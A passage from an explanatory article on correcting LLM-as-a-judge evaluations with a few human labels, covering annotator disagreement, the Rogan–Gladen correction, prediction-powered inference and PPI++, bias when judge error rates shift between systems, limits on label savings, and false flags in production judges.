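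These results depend on a model of the raters, because the datasets contained only forced-choice human labels. Guerdan and colleagues calculated what the response sets would look like under different assumptions about β, the probability that a rater who ticked the negative label would also have marked the positive one as reasonable. They took the range of β from the judges, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. For fluency on SummEval, β ran from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges, so models do resolve doubt differently. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure selected judges nearly as well as response sets did. How often people's β is high enough to make forced-choice measures noticeably worse is still unknown.

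That measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's label distribution from the human one, which heavily penalises a judge for never using a label that people do use. The Jensen–Shannon measure of Elangovan and colleagues is less reliable here because it also starts from forced choices. A company with old labels can ask for both kinds of rating on about 100 texts, estimate how its raters choose when they are unsure, and recover most of the benefit. For new labels, the easiest fix is to add a "maybe" option and clearly instruct raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

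### Asking a judge to predict the split

A judge could estimate what share of people would choose each label, rather than give one verdict. This would preserve the disagreement and show the company which answers need a human reader.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict disagreement among people labelling hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. One measure is the average of |p − q|, where p is the share of people who choose a label and q is the share the model predicts. Another is the correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), which is high when the model predicts disagreement on the same texts that divide people. A model can do well on the second measure and badly on the first, because if it predicts 20% where the true share is 80%, it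 has the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority.

Asking the model to state a percentage worked better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. On the texts that divided people most, stated percentages were a closer match to the human percentages in 98% of comparisons. Telling ordinary chat models to think step by step improved the match on those texts in 70% of comparisons. But models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18%. Ni and colleagues suspect that training a model towards a single right answer makes it worse at predicting a range of answers. Adding examples to the prompt mostly helped with hate speech, but on chatbot answers it moved the predicted percentages further from the human ones in every comparison.

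Newer results are not much better. Lail had gpt-5.6-terra predict how 100 people would label each sentence pair in ChaosNLI. Roughly 24 percentage points of the predicted distribution were on the wrong labels, three times the error when one half of the annotators predicts the other half. The model's stated confidence averaged above 90 out of 100. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using texts from a collection in which all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the texts. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that recent research has found a partial match between human and model disagreement that varies by model.

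### Do models and people hesitate over the same texts?

Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic. They took a classification task from each of 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts for each, and gave the same instructions to 13 LLMs and three people. In the seven tasks where the people agreed more, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the people's alpha was only 0.28, and those models' was between 0.29 and 0.44. The models were always compared with individual people, so they had no advantage from pooling.

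The models also disagreed with one another mainly where people did. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that apply the label, so 0 means unanimity and 0.5 an even split. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the average was 0.075 on texts where the three people agreed and 0.250 where they did not. In the tasks with lower human agreement, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Crowdworkers struggled with the same texts. If the difficulty lies in the text or the instructions, a judge that disagrees with a human label isn't necessarily wrong.

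The claim that models match people deserves caution. The three human raters were the researchers themselves, and they had no training or practice round. A trained team would probably have agreed more and set a higher standard. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. Finally, the tasks were yes-or-no questions about content, such as whether a text concerns taxes. The judges in the software study instead scored qualities like conciseness on a scale, where people and models can differ in severity as well as in what they notice.

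The finding about shared difficulty is compatible with the models' poor predictions of label splits. Thirteen models can disagree with one another on the same texts that people disagree on, even if none of them can predict whether people would split 50–50 or 80–20. The company could therefore use disagreement among several models to find answers that need a closer look, without relying on any model's estimate of what share of customers would object.

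Nakamura and colleagues suggest first using those cases to improve the instructions, then reporting a range for whatever remains ambiguous. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 answers are clearly acceptable, 2,500 are clearly unacceptable and 1,500 are defensible either way. The share of acceptable answers is then between 60% and 75%, depending on how the company treats the ambiguous ones. People need to check only a random subset for ambiguity to correct the estimate based on the models' disagreement. If the company requires 70% before it releases a new version, whether the version passes depends on the company's policy for ambiguous answers, and collecting more votes on them won't settle that policy.

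## How can a few human labels correct a large automatic evaluation?

Suppose the company has decided how its panel should treat ambiguous answers, and accepts the panel's labels as the truth. It can then use its 200 labels to correct the judge's estimate of the share of all 10,000 answers that are acceptable.

### Why the raw score is wrong

The judge in the example has a sensitivity q₁ of 0.9 and a specificity q₀ of 0.7. If θ is the true share of acceptable answers, the law of total probability gives the share p that the judge accepts:

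p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

For the current assistant, this gives 66%, but the true share is 60%. If a new version raises the true share to 65%, the judge accepts 58.5% + 10.5% = 69%, so the score rises by only three points when the true improvement is five. The two kinds of error cancel when the true share is 75%. Above that, the raw score is too low, so an assistant with 90% acceptable answers would score only 84%.

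Running the judge on more answers does not help. With 10,000 verdicts, the company would report 66%, with the usual 95% margin of error of 0.9 points, when the true share is 60%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates and 1,000 verdicts. The 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of θ.

### Solving for the true share

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

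θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The numerator subtracts 0.30, the share of answers the judge would accept if every answer were bad. The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.6, and dividing by it undoes the shrinkage. The raw score of 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.30)/0.6 = 60%, and 69% becomes 65%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

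The correction can change a comparison substantially even when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The raw overlap rate was about 20% for pairs of AI reviewers and 5% to 8% for pairs that included a human. Correcting for these error rates leaves 20% unchanged but lowers a raw 6% to about 3%, because about half of the matches found at that rate are false positives.

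In practice the company has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from its labels, which adds uncertainty. If the judge gives n verdicts, and the labelled set has m₁ answers that the panel accepted and m₀ that it rejected, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

The first term is the chance variation in the judge's acceptance rate, which shrinks as the judge evaluates more answers. The second is the uncertainty about specificity, which matters more when many answers are bad, and the third is the uncertainty about sensitivity, which matters more when many are good. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 labels (120 accepted, 80 rejected), the three terms account for 3%, 59% and 38% of the total, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the labels. Dividing by J² enlarges the standard error by the same factor as the differences between systems,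 which is 1.67 when J is 0.6 and 5 when J is 0.2.

Having very few labels of one kind can produce impossible corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an LLM judge checked whether recommended films were in a catalogue, and the estimate of its specificity rested on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The formula also can't recover missed defects when the judge flags none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected estimate was still zero or less.

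### Dividing the labels between good and bad answers

Since the uncertainty comes from two error rates, Lee and colleagues ask how many labels to spend on each. Their rule for the most precise result is

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1)·√((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)).

The first factor raises the number of rejected answers to label when the judge rejects a lot, and the second raises the number of whichever kind the judge gets wrong more often. The company would start with a pilot of, say, ten answers of each kind to get rough error rates, then use the rule to divide the remaining labels. In the example, it would label 94 rejected and 106 accepted answers, giving a 95% margin of 8.4 points, compared with 8.6 for a random sample of 80 rejected and 120 accepted.

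The rule improves more on an equal split when nearly all answers are good. If 95% were acceptable, 100 labels of each kind would give a margin of 9.3 points, and the rule would give 7.5. But labeling 200 answers picked at random would give a slightly smaller margin, 7.2 points. The rule's derivation assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose acceptance rate is close to the true share, but this judge would accept only 87%.

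The rule is also hard to apply because nobody knows which answers the panel will reject until the panel has read them. To find 94 rejected answers, the panel would have to label about 235, and the company might as well use all of those labels. Looking for bad answers only among those the judge rejected would leave out the judge's false acceptances and make its specificity look too high. The rule is most useful when the company already has answers of known quality, such as confirmed complaints.

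Lee and colleagues tested the whole procedure on Chatbot Arena votes for six chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. The correction reduced the average bias for every chatbot, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

### Adding the judge's average error

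Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, takes a different route that does not use sensitivity or specificity. Let Y be 1 if the panel accepts an answer and 0 if not, and let Ŷ be the same for the judge. Then, for any judge at all,

average of Y = average of Ŷ + average of (Y − Ŷ).

The company can compute the average of Ŷ on all 10,000 answers without human labels. It estimates the average of Y − Ŷ, the judge's mean error with the sign reversed, from the 200 labelled answers. The panel accepted 120 of these and the judge accepted 132, so the estimate is −6 percentage points. If the judge accepts 68% of all the answers, the PPI estimate is 68% − 6% = 62%.

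Averaged over possible labelled samples, this estimate is right however bad the judge is. If the judge accepted everything, its average would be 100%, the correction would be −40 points, and the estimate would equal the panel's own 60%. The Rogan–Gladen formula fails for a judge whose verdicts carry no information, but PPI still works if people have labelled a random sample of the same conversations. PPI works the same way for scores from 1 to 5 as for yes-or-no verdicts.

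A useful judge makes the estimate more precise because its errors vary less than the labels do. Among the 200 answers, the error Y − Ŷ is zero for 164, −1 for 24 and +1 for 12, which gives a variance of 0.176, compared with 0.24 for the labels. Estimating the mean error therefore takes fewer labels than estimating the share of good answers directly.

For PPI to work, the labelled answers must be a random sample of the 10,000, or at least a sample with known chances of selection. If the company samples refund questions at twice the usual rate, each one should count half as much in the mean error. If it uses earlier labels to choose what to label next, it needs a special version of the method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation don't allow for such choices. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*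 (2026) points out that the labels must also play no part in producing the judge's verdicts. If the company fitted its rubric to these 200 labels, it would underestimate the judge's error, so it would need fresh labels for the correction.

### How much weight to give the judge

Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ to deal with this:

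estimate = h + λ(p − p_L),

where h is the share of labelled answers that the panel accepts, p_L is the share of the same answers that the judge accepts, and p is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. With many more verdicts than labels, the most precise choice is

λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / Var(Ŷ),

which the company can estimate from the labelled set. For yes-or-no verdicts it has a simple meaning. The panel accepted 108 of the 132 answers that the judge accepted (82%) and 12 of the 68 that it rejected (18%). The difference, 0.64, is the weight. If the judge guessed at random, the two percentages would be about equal and the weight would be close to zero.

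Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, start from the same percentages. Their estimator replaces each verdict with the share of answers given that verdict that the panel accepts, so an acceptance counts as 0.82 and a rejection as 0.18. It averages these values over all the answers and adds the mean error that remains on the labelled ones. If the judge accepts 68% of the 10,000 answers, the average is 0.68 × 0.82 + 0.32 × 0.18, or about 61.5%. They prove that with large samples no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance without further assumptions. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is equally precise, as is fitting θ, q₀ and q₁ together by maximum likelihood. For every imperfect judge that does better than guessing, plain PPI is less precise than these, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise.

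PPI++ and the estimator of Chen and colleagues can differ when the judge gives scores. PPI++ multiplies every score by the same weight, so it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The estimator of Chen and colleagues can learn a separate average human label for each score. In their simulations with a judge that used a three-point scale, all the corrected methods gave valid intervals, but their estimator gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the steps were unequal.

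The correction can also be more precise when it uses the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. *Beyond Hard Labels* tested this by estimating how the frequency of hate speech, opinion and kinds of protest differed between groups of texts. Across three models and three datasets, using probabilities instead of verdicts in a PPI-style correction lowered the typical error by 3% to 21%. Without human labels, probabilities gave a lower error than verdicts in only five of the nine model-dataset pairs.

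### What 200 labels achieve

If the company estimates q₀ and q₁ from a random labelled set, the Rogan–Gladen corrected share also equals h + λ(p − p_L), with λ = 1/J, or 1.67 here. The four methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust h when the judge accepts 66% of the labelled answers but 68% overall. The margins below are for 95% confidence, a true share of 60%, 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited verdicts. With only 10,000 verdicts, each margin would grow by less than 0.2 points.

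| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 0.64 | 61.3% | 5.3 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 62.0% | 5.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 63.3% | 8.6 |

So the company would get a more precise result by ignoring the judge than by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. The two-point gap between 66% and 68% could mean that the labelled sample happened to contain fewer good answers than usual. It could also mean that the judge made fewer false acceptances or more false rejections in the sample, which may still contain the usual share of good answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula treats the estimated error rates as exact, so it attributes the whole gap to the quality of the answers, then multiplies it by 1.67 because the judge's errors shrink real differences. PPI++ adjusts the estimate only as much as a gap of that size usually justifies.

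With unlimited verdicts, the variance for any weight is

[ θ(1 − θ) − 2λ·Cov(Y, Ŷ) + λ²·p(1 − p) ] / m,

where m is the number of labels. As λ rises from zero, the variance falls until the weight reaches 0.64, then climbs. At twice that weight, 1.28, the judge's help has gone, and any larger weight adds more noise than information. A weaker judge has a smaller best weight and a larger 1/J, so Rogan–Gladen overshoots by more. These are the margins for three judges under the same conditions:

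| Sensitivity, specificity | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 7.5 | 6.2 |

Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and the labelled set is large, the condition is

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

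No judge with q below about 0.854 can meet this condition. A judge with q = 0.9 meets it when the true share is between 17% and 83%.

The corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one, a point that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* takes from epidemiology. If 70% of the answers are acceptable, the judge in the example accepts 72%, an error of two points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 4.2 points. But the company can't know that the raw score is this close without estimating the true share in some other way.

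Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pairing, as labels. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++ and its equivalents. The methods ranked as predicted. But a textbook interval from the same number of human labels alone would be only about 23 to 26 points wide, so verdicts from judges this weak seem to have added nothing.

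These margins leave out one advantage of Rogan–Gladen, which is that it can use labels from one version of the assistant to evaluate another, provided the judge errs at the same rates on both. Suppose the 200 labels come from the old version, and 65% of the new version's answers are really acceptable but the judge accepts 69%. Rogan–Gladen gives 65%. Plain PPI gives 63% and PPI++ gives 61.9%, because both assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of those being evaluated.

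### Deciding whether a system passes

Sometimes the company only needs to know whether the assistant exceeds a threshold, such as 70% of answers being acceptable. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that threshold to the judge's scale. If the judge accepts 90% of acceptable answers and 30% of unacceptable ones, it would accept 0.9 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 72% of the answers from an assistant exactly at the threshold. The test then adds an allowance for chance, so that an assistant at or below the threshold passes at most 5% of the time.

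If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the assistant would pass with a raw score of 72.7% on 10,000 answers, or 71.2% after correction. With error rates estimated from the 200 labels, it needs a raw score of 76.1%, or 76.8% after correction. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate the rates the "Oracle Gap". A test on the 200 human labels alone would require the panel to accept 75.3%, so using this judge makes the test slightly harder to pass. Feng and colleagues accept that tests based on PPI are more likely to pass a good system, but they prefer to estimate the error rates explicitly because a developer can then see what is wrong with a judge and choose a better one.

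### Using limits on the error rates

A company may have too few labels to estimate the error rates well, but still be confident that they are no worse than some limit. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. For a judge that accepts 66% of answers, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the true share lies between 51% and 73%. The lower end is the case where the judge never rejects a good answer, and the upper end the case where it never accepts a bad one. More verdicts would not narrow this range, because it reflects ignorance about the judge rather than chance. Without any such limits, verdicts alone are compatible with every share from 0% to 100%. That remains true if the company asks ten models and they all agree,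 since models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, fit θ and the two error rates together by maximum likelihood, but restrict each error rate to a range computed from the labels. With few labels, this stops the fit from settling on implausible error rates. They use 75% ranges, which reduce variance but add some bias because they will fairly often exclude the true rate. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the other methods that treat all texts alike. When they also divided the texts by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best competing method. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

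## When does the correction fail, and how many labels can it save?

Every correction measures the judge's errors on labelled answers and assumes that something about those errors also holds for the unlabelled ones.

| Correction | What must be the same for labelled and unlabelled answers |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Plain PPI | The judge's average error |
| PPI++ | The share of good answers among those the judge accepts, and among those it rejects |

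If the company labels a random sample of the 10,000 answers, all three conditions hold, apart from sampling error. If it reuses labels for answers from an older version of the assistant, and the share of good answers has changed since, only the condition for the Rogan–Gladen correction can still hold. Lee and colleagues prefer that correction for this reason.

That condition is still hard to meet. The judge's verdicts must not depend on any feature, other than quality, that differs between the two versions. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of short bad answers but only 40% of long ones. Three quarters of the old version's bad answers are short, so the judge's specificity is 0.7. Only a quarter of the new version's bad answers are short, so the specificity falls to 0.5, even though the judge has not changed. Sensitivity is 0.9 for both versions.

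| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 60% | 60% |
| Accepted by the judge | 66% | 74% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 60% | 73% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% |

The judge shows an 8-point gap where there is none, and the borrowed correction enlarges it to 13 points. With 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts on each version, the 95% margin of error on that gap would be only about 3 points, so the company would be confident of an improvement that didn't happen. With the old labels, plain PPI would put the new version at 68% and PPI++ would put it at 65%, which are also wrong, but neither method enlarges the gap.

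In general, if the judge has sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ on the labelled system, and q₁′ and q₀′ on a new system whose true share is θ, the corrected share is off by

[θ(q₁′ − q₁) − (1 − θ)(q₀′ − q₀)] / J,

where J belongs to the labelled system. Here that is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 13 points. Extra test cases don't help. As Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out, they only make the biased estimate more precise. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers and correcting each group on its own. That would work here, but only if the company already suspects length, and its 200 labels would include only about 20 long bad answers from which to estimate the specificity.

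### A correction that reversed a comparison

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler simulated two systems, one truly 5 points better than the other, and a judge with a J of 0.3 on the worse one. As the judge's J on the better system rose, using the same error rates to correct both systems introduced more error. By a J of 0.6, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. PPI++ with labels from both systems stayed reliable throughout.

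Fiedler then tried real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. The models under test were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A third of the questions supplied the labels. To imitate a company with labels for its old system only, Fiedler estimated the error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. These are the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen, in percentage points:

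| | Biology, Mistral | Biology, Gemma 4 | Maths, Mistral | Maths, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In biology, Mistral accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction turned a true lead of 5 points into a deficit of 33, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Using separate error rates for the two models gave an interval that included the true lead, but it ran from −64 to +53 because the judge's J on Gemma 3 was only 0.09. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead. With a judge this weak, it relies almost entirely on the labels, and all these figures come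 from one random split of the questions, so some of the overestimate may be due to which questions happened to be labeled.

The maths results are more worrying in one respect, because nothing looked wrong beforehand. The judges' J values were moderate, and the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind when the models were really tied. When two systems are this close, a small mismatch in error rates is enough to make one falsely appear better. Conversely, the difference between two models can be almost exactly right even when both scores are far off. In law, Mistral's raw verdicts put the models at 72% and 70%, when they had really scored 33% and 31%.

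Fiedler advises anyone comparing systems to report sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, along with the difference in J and its confidence interval. If J is low or the difference is large, it is better to weaken the claim than to try other estimators until one looks good. Checking takes labels from every system, so borrowing saves fewer of them. The company should also look at the two error rates themselves. A judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 on one version, and 0.7 and 0.9 on the next, has a J of 0.6 on both. But applying the first pair of rates to the second version would give a corrected estimate of 27% when the true value is 60%.

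### Ranking systems with no labels

If a judge's error rates are the same for every system, the company can rank the systems without any labels, provided the judge is more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this for yes-or-no verdicts in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. The share of answers the judge accepts always rises with the share that are good, so the system with the higher acceptance rate is better. But without labels, the company can't tell how good either system is or how far apart they are. Acceptance rates of 66% and 69% mean a true gap of 3 points if the judge is perfect, but 5 points if its J is 0.6.

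With three or more score levels, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge scores two systems' answers from 1 to 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | True average if the judge is perfect | True average if it gives half the answers that deserve a 1 a 2 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| System B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.1 | 1.8 |

System B is better if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge is lenient with the worst answers and otherwise accurate, 60% of B's answers deserve a 1 and system A is better. Both explanations fit the verdicts exactly, and in both the judge treats the two systems alike, so we cannot tell which is right by collecting more verdicts.

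Vossler and colleagues deal with this by treating the judge's error rates as uncertain, letting its behaviour vary between systems, and checking whether the ranking holds. They tested the method on 19 models' answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with two weak judges. Their 95% intervals for the models' ranks were right 85% of the time, which is short of 95% but better than the 72% for intervals that allowed only for chance. In Fiedler's biology test, even the yes-or-no ranking was wrong because the error rates differed between the models, and nobody would have known this without labels.

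### High agreement and wrong rankings

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still rank systems badly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that when a judge agrees with people at a rate of r, its raw score for a system can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 85% agreement, one system's score could be 15 points too high and another's 15 points too low, so only a gap of more than 30 points guarantees the right order. To guarantee the order of two systems 2 points apart, agreement must exceed 99% on both.

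A realistic setup can come close to that worst case. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing a system's answers with its own, and it is right on 80 questions out of 100. A system that gets the same 80 right and 5 more differs from the judge on those 5, so it scores 95. A better system that gets the same 80 right and 10 more scores 90. Scores fall as systems improve on the judge, because it marks every correct answer that differs from its own as a mistake.

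Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they replaced the answer key with Llama-3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, the ranking of ten leading models from mid-2024 was badly scrambled. The ranking stayed almost intact when they used a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. The simulated judge's errors did not depend on which model it was marking, whereas real models tend to make the same mistakes.

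### At most half the labels

The safe way to compare systems is therefore to label some of each system's answers and use the judge to stretch those labels. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit as a saving factor, the variance of an estimate from the labels alone divided by its variance with the judge's help. A factor of 2 means that 100 labels and a judge are as precise as 200 labels. For PPI++, the factor is at most

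1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on that system's answers. For the company's judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a true share of 60%, ρ² is 0.385 and the limit is 1.63. So 200 labels do the work of about 325, however many verdicts the judge gives. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it sees only the labels and yes-or-no verdicts.

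The main theorem concerns systems that are at least as good as the judge. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the system gives good answers, then ρ² is at most one half. The saving factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

If 90% of a system's answers are good and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.6, the judge agrees with people on 85% of the answers. Although that agreement is high, ρ² is only 0.15 and the saving factor is 1.17, so 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about the same precision as 235 labels alone. Of the answers the judge accepts, 95% are good, and so are 64% of those it rejects. The verdict changes the odds a little, but the best guess at the human label is "good" either way.

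This leads to a short proof, adapted from one that Dorner and colleagues give. Let b be the true share of good answers, and let c be the share of good answers among those with a given verdict (0.95 or 0.64 in the example). Once the verdict is known, the label still has variance c(1 − c), compared with b(1 − b) before. The part of the variance that remains is therefore

1 − ρ² = E[c(1 − c)] / (b(1 − b)).

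Someone guessing the label from the verdict does best to pick the likelier label each time, and is then wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c). With only two verdicts, the possible strategies are to follow the judge, to do the reverse, or to give the same guess every time. If the judge's agreement is between one half and b, none of these is right more often than b, so the average of min(c, 1 − c) is at least 1 − b. The larger of c and 1 − c is never below one half, so c(1 − c) is at least half of the smaller one. Hence

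E[c(1 − c)] ≥ (1 − b)/2, and 1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b).

The saving factor is then at most 2b, so it can't exceed 2. For a system with 90% good answers, the limit is 1.8, and the saving factor for the judge in the example is well below that.

In tests on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench, the limit on the saving factor was usually below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the system. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading 2024 models judged the far weaker Llama-2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped, raising the limit slightly above 2 for a model 5 points less accurate than its judge. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference. The limit exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4 and in one when Llama-3.1 405B did. All these models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

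The limit of 2 assumes that the labels come from a random sample of the system's own answers and that nothing else is known about the judge. It doesn't apply to methods that accept some bias, like that of Shen and colleagues, or to the Rogan–Gladen correction with borrowed error rates. If the company knew the judge's error rates on the new version exactly, it could correct the score without any new labels. The limit comes from measuring the judge's errors afresh on every system, and the biology result shows what can go wrong when someone skips that step.

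In the extreme case, a system answers yes-or-no questions and gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The saving factor is then at most 1.125.

### When judging is easier than doing

The theorem does not apply if the judge assesses answers correctly more often than the system answers correctly. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 4. The judge could be more accurate than the system when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, the judge might be able to run a program against tests, or have the warranty terms in its prompt when the assistant must first find them.

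It is an open question how often judging an answer is easier than producing one. Vossler and colleagues cite evidence that models can often recognise correct answers they cannot produce, but also that how well a model judges answers to a set of questions is closely tied to how well it answers them. Their own rankings became less certain as the GPQA questions became harder. Where there is no answer key or test to run, it is safer to assume that a judge will struggle with the same questions as the system being evaluated.

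Even an excellent judge becomes less useful as the system improves. These are the limits for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, which agrees with people 95% of the time on every system:

| Good answers | Saving factor | What 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.1 | 1,020 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 750 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 510 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 360 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 230 |

### Rare failures

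On the 99% system, this judge would reject about 590 of 10,000 answers. About 95 of those would be bad (95% of 100) and 495 would be good (5% of 9,900), so a company using the judge to find and fix bad answers would spend most of its time reading good ones.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Its LLM judges look for failures such as mishandled crises, false claims and excessive praise, and analysts review what they flag. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures flagged over six months, it confirmed 6% of them.

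A vendor's upgrade of one judge model also cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and an investigation found that only the measurement had changed. So error rates may not carry over to a new version of the judge either. A new judge is easier to deal with than a new version of the assistant, because the company can run it on the answers it has already labelled.

MagicSchool made three changes to 21 of its evaluators. A failure now reaches the main queue only if every run of the judge fails the response, with up to five runs. The team chose a judge model separately for each evaluator. It also softened many of the rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass anything debatable, or to consider the response as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a checklist. On 2,482 artificial test cases the results were:

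| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The drop in flags is so large that the changes almost certainly helped, but the exact figures are less certain. The team tuned the evaluators on the same test cases, and it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. That difference may explain some of the rise in real failures. The team also did not test the three changes separately.

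Repeated runs can remove only errors that vary from run to run. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers at random, three independent runs will all fail a given good answer about once in 8,000 times. Repetition doesn't help if the judge misreads a particular kind of answer every time. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes such consistent errors in a judge that checks database queries. It traced about two thirds of 148 false flags to one recurring mistake. Two newer judge models corrected more than 94% of those cases.

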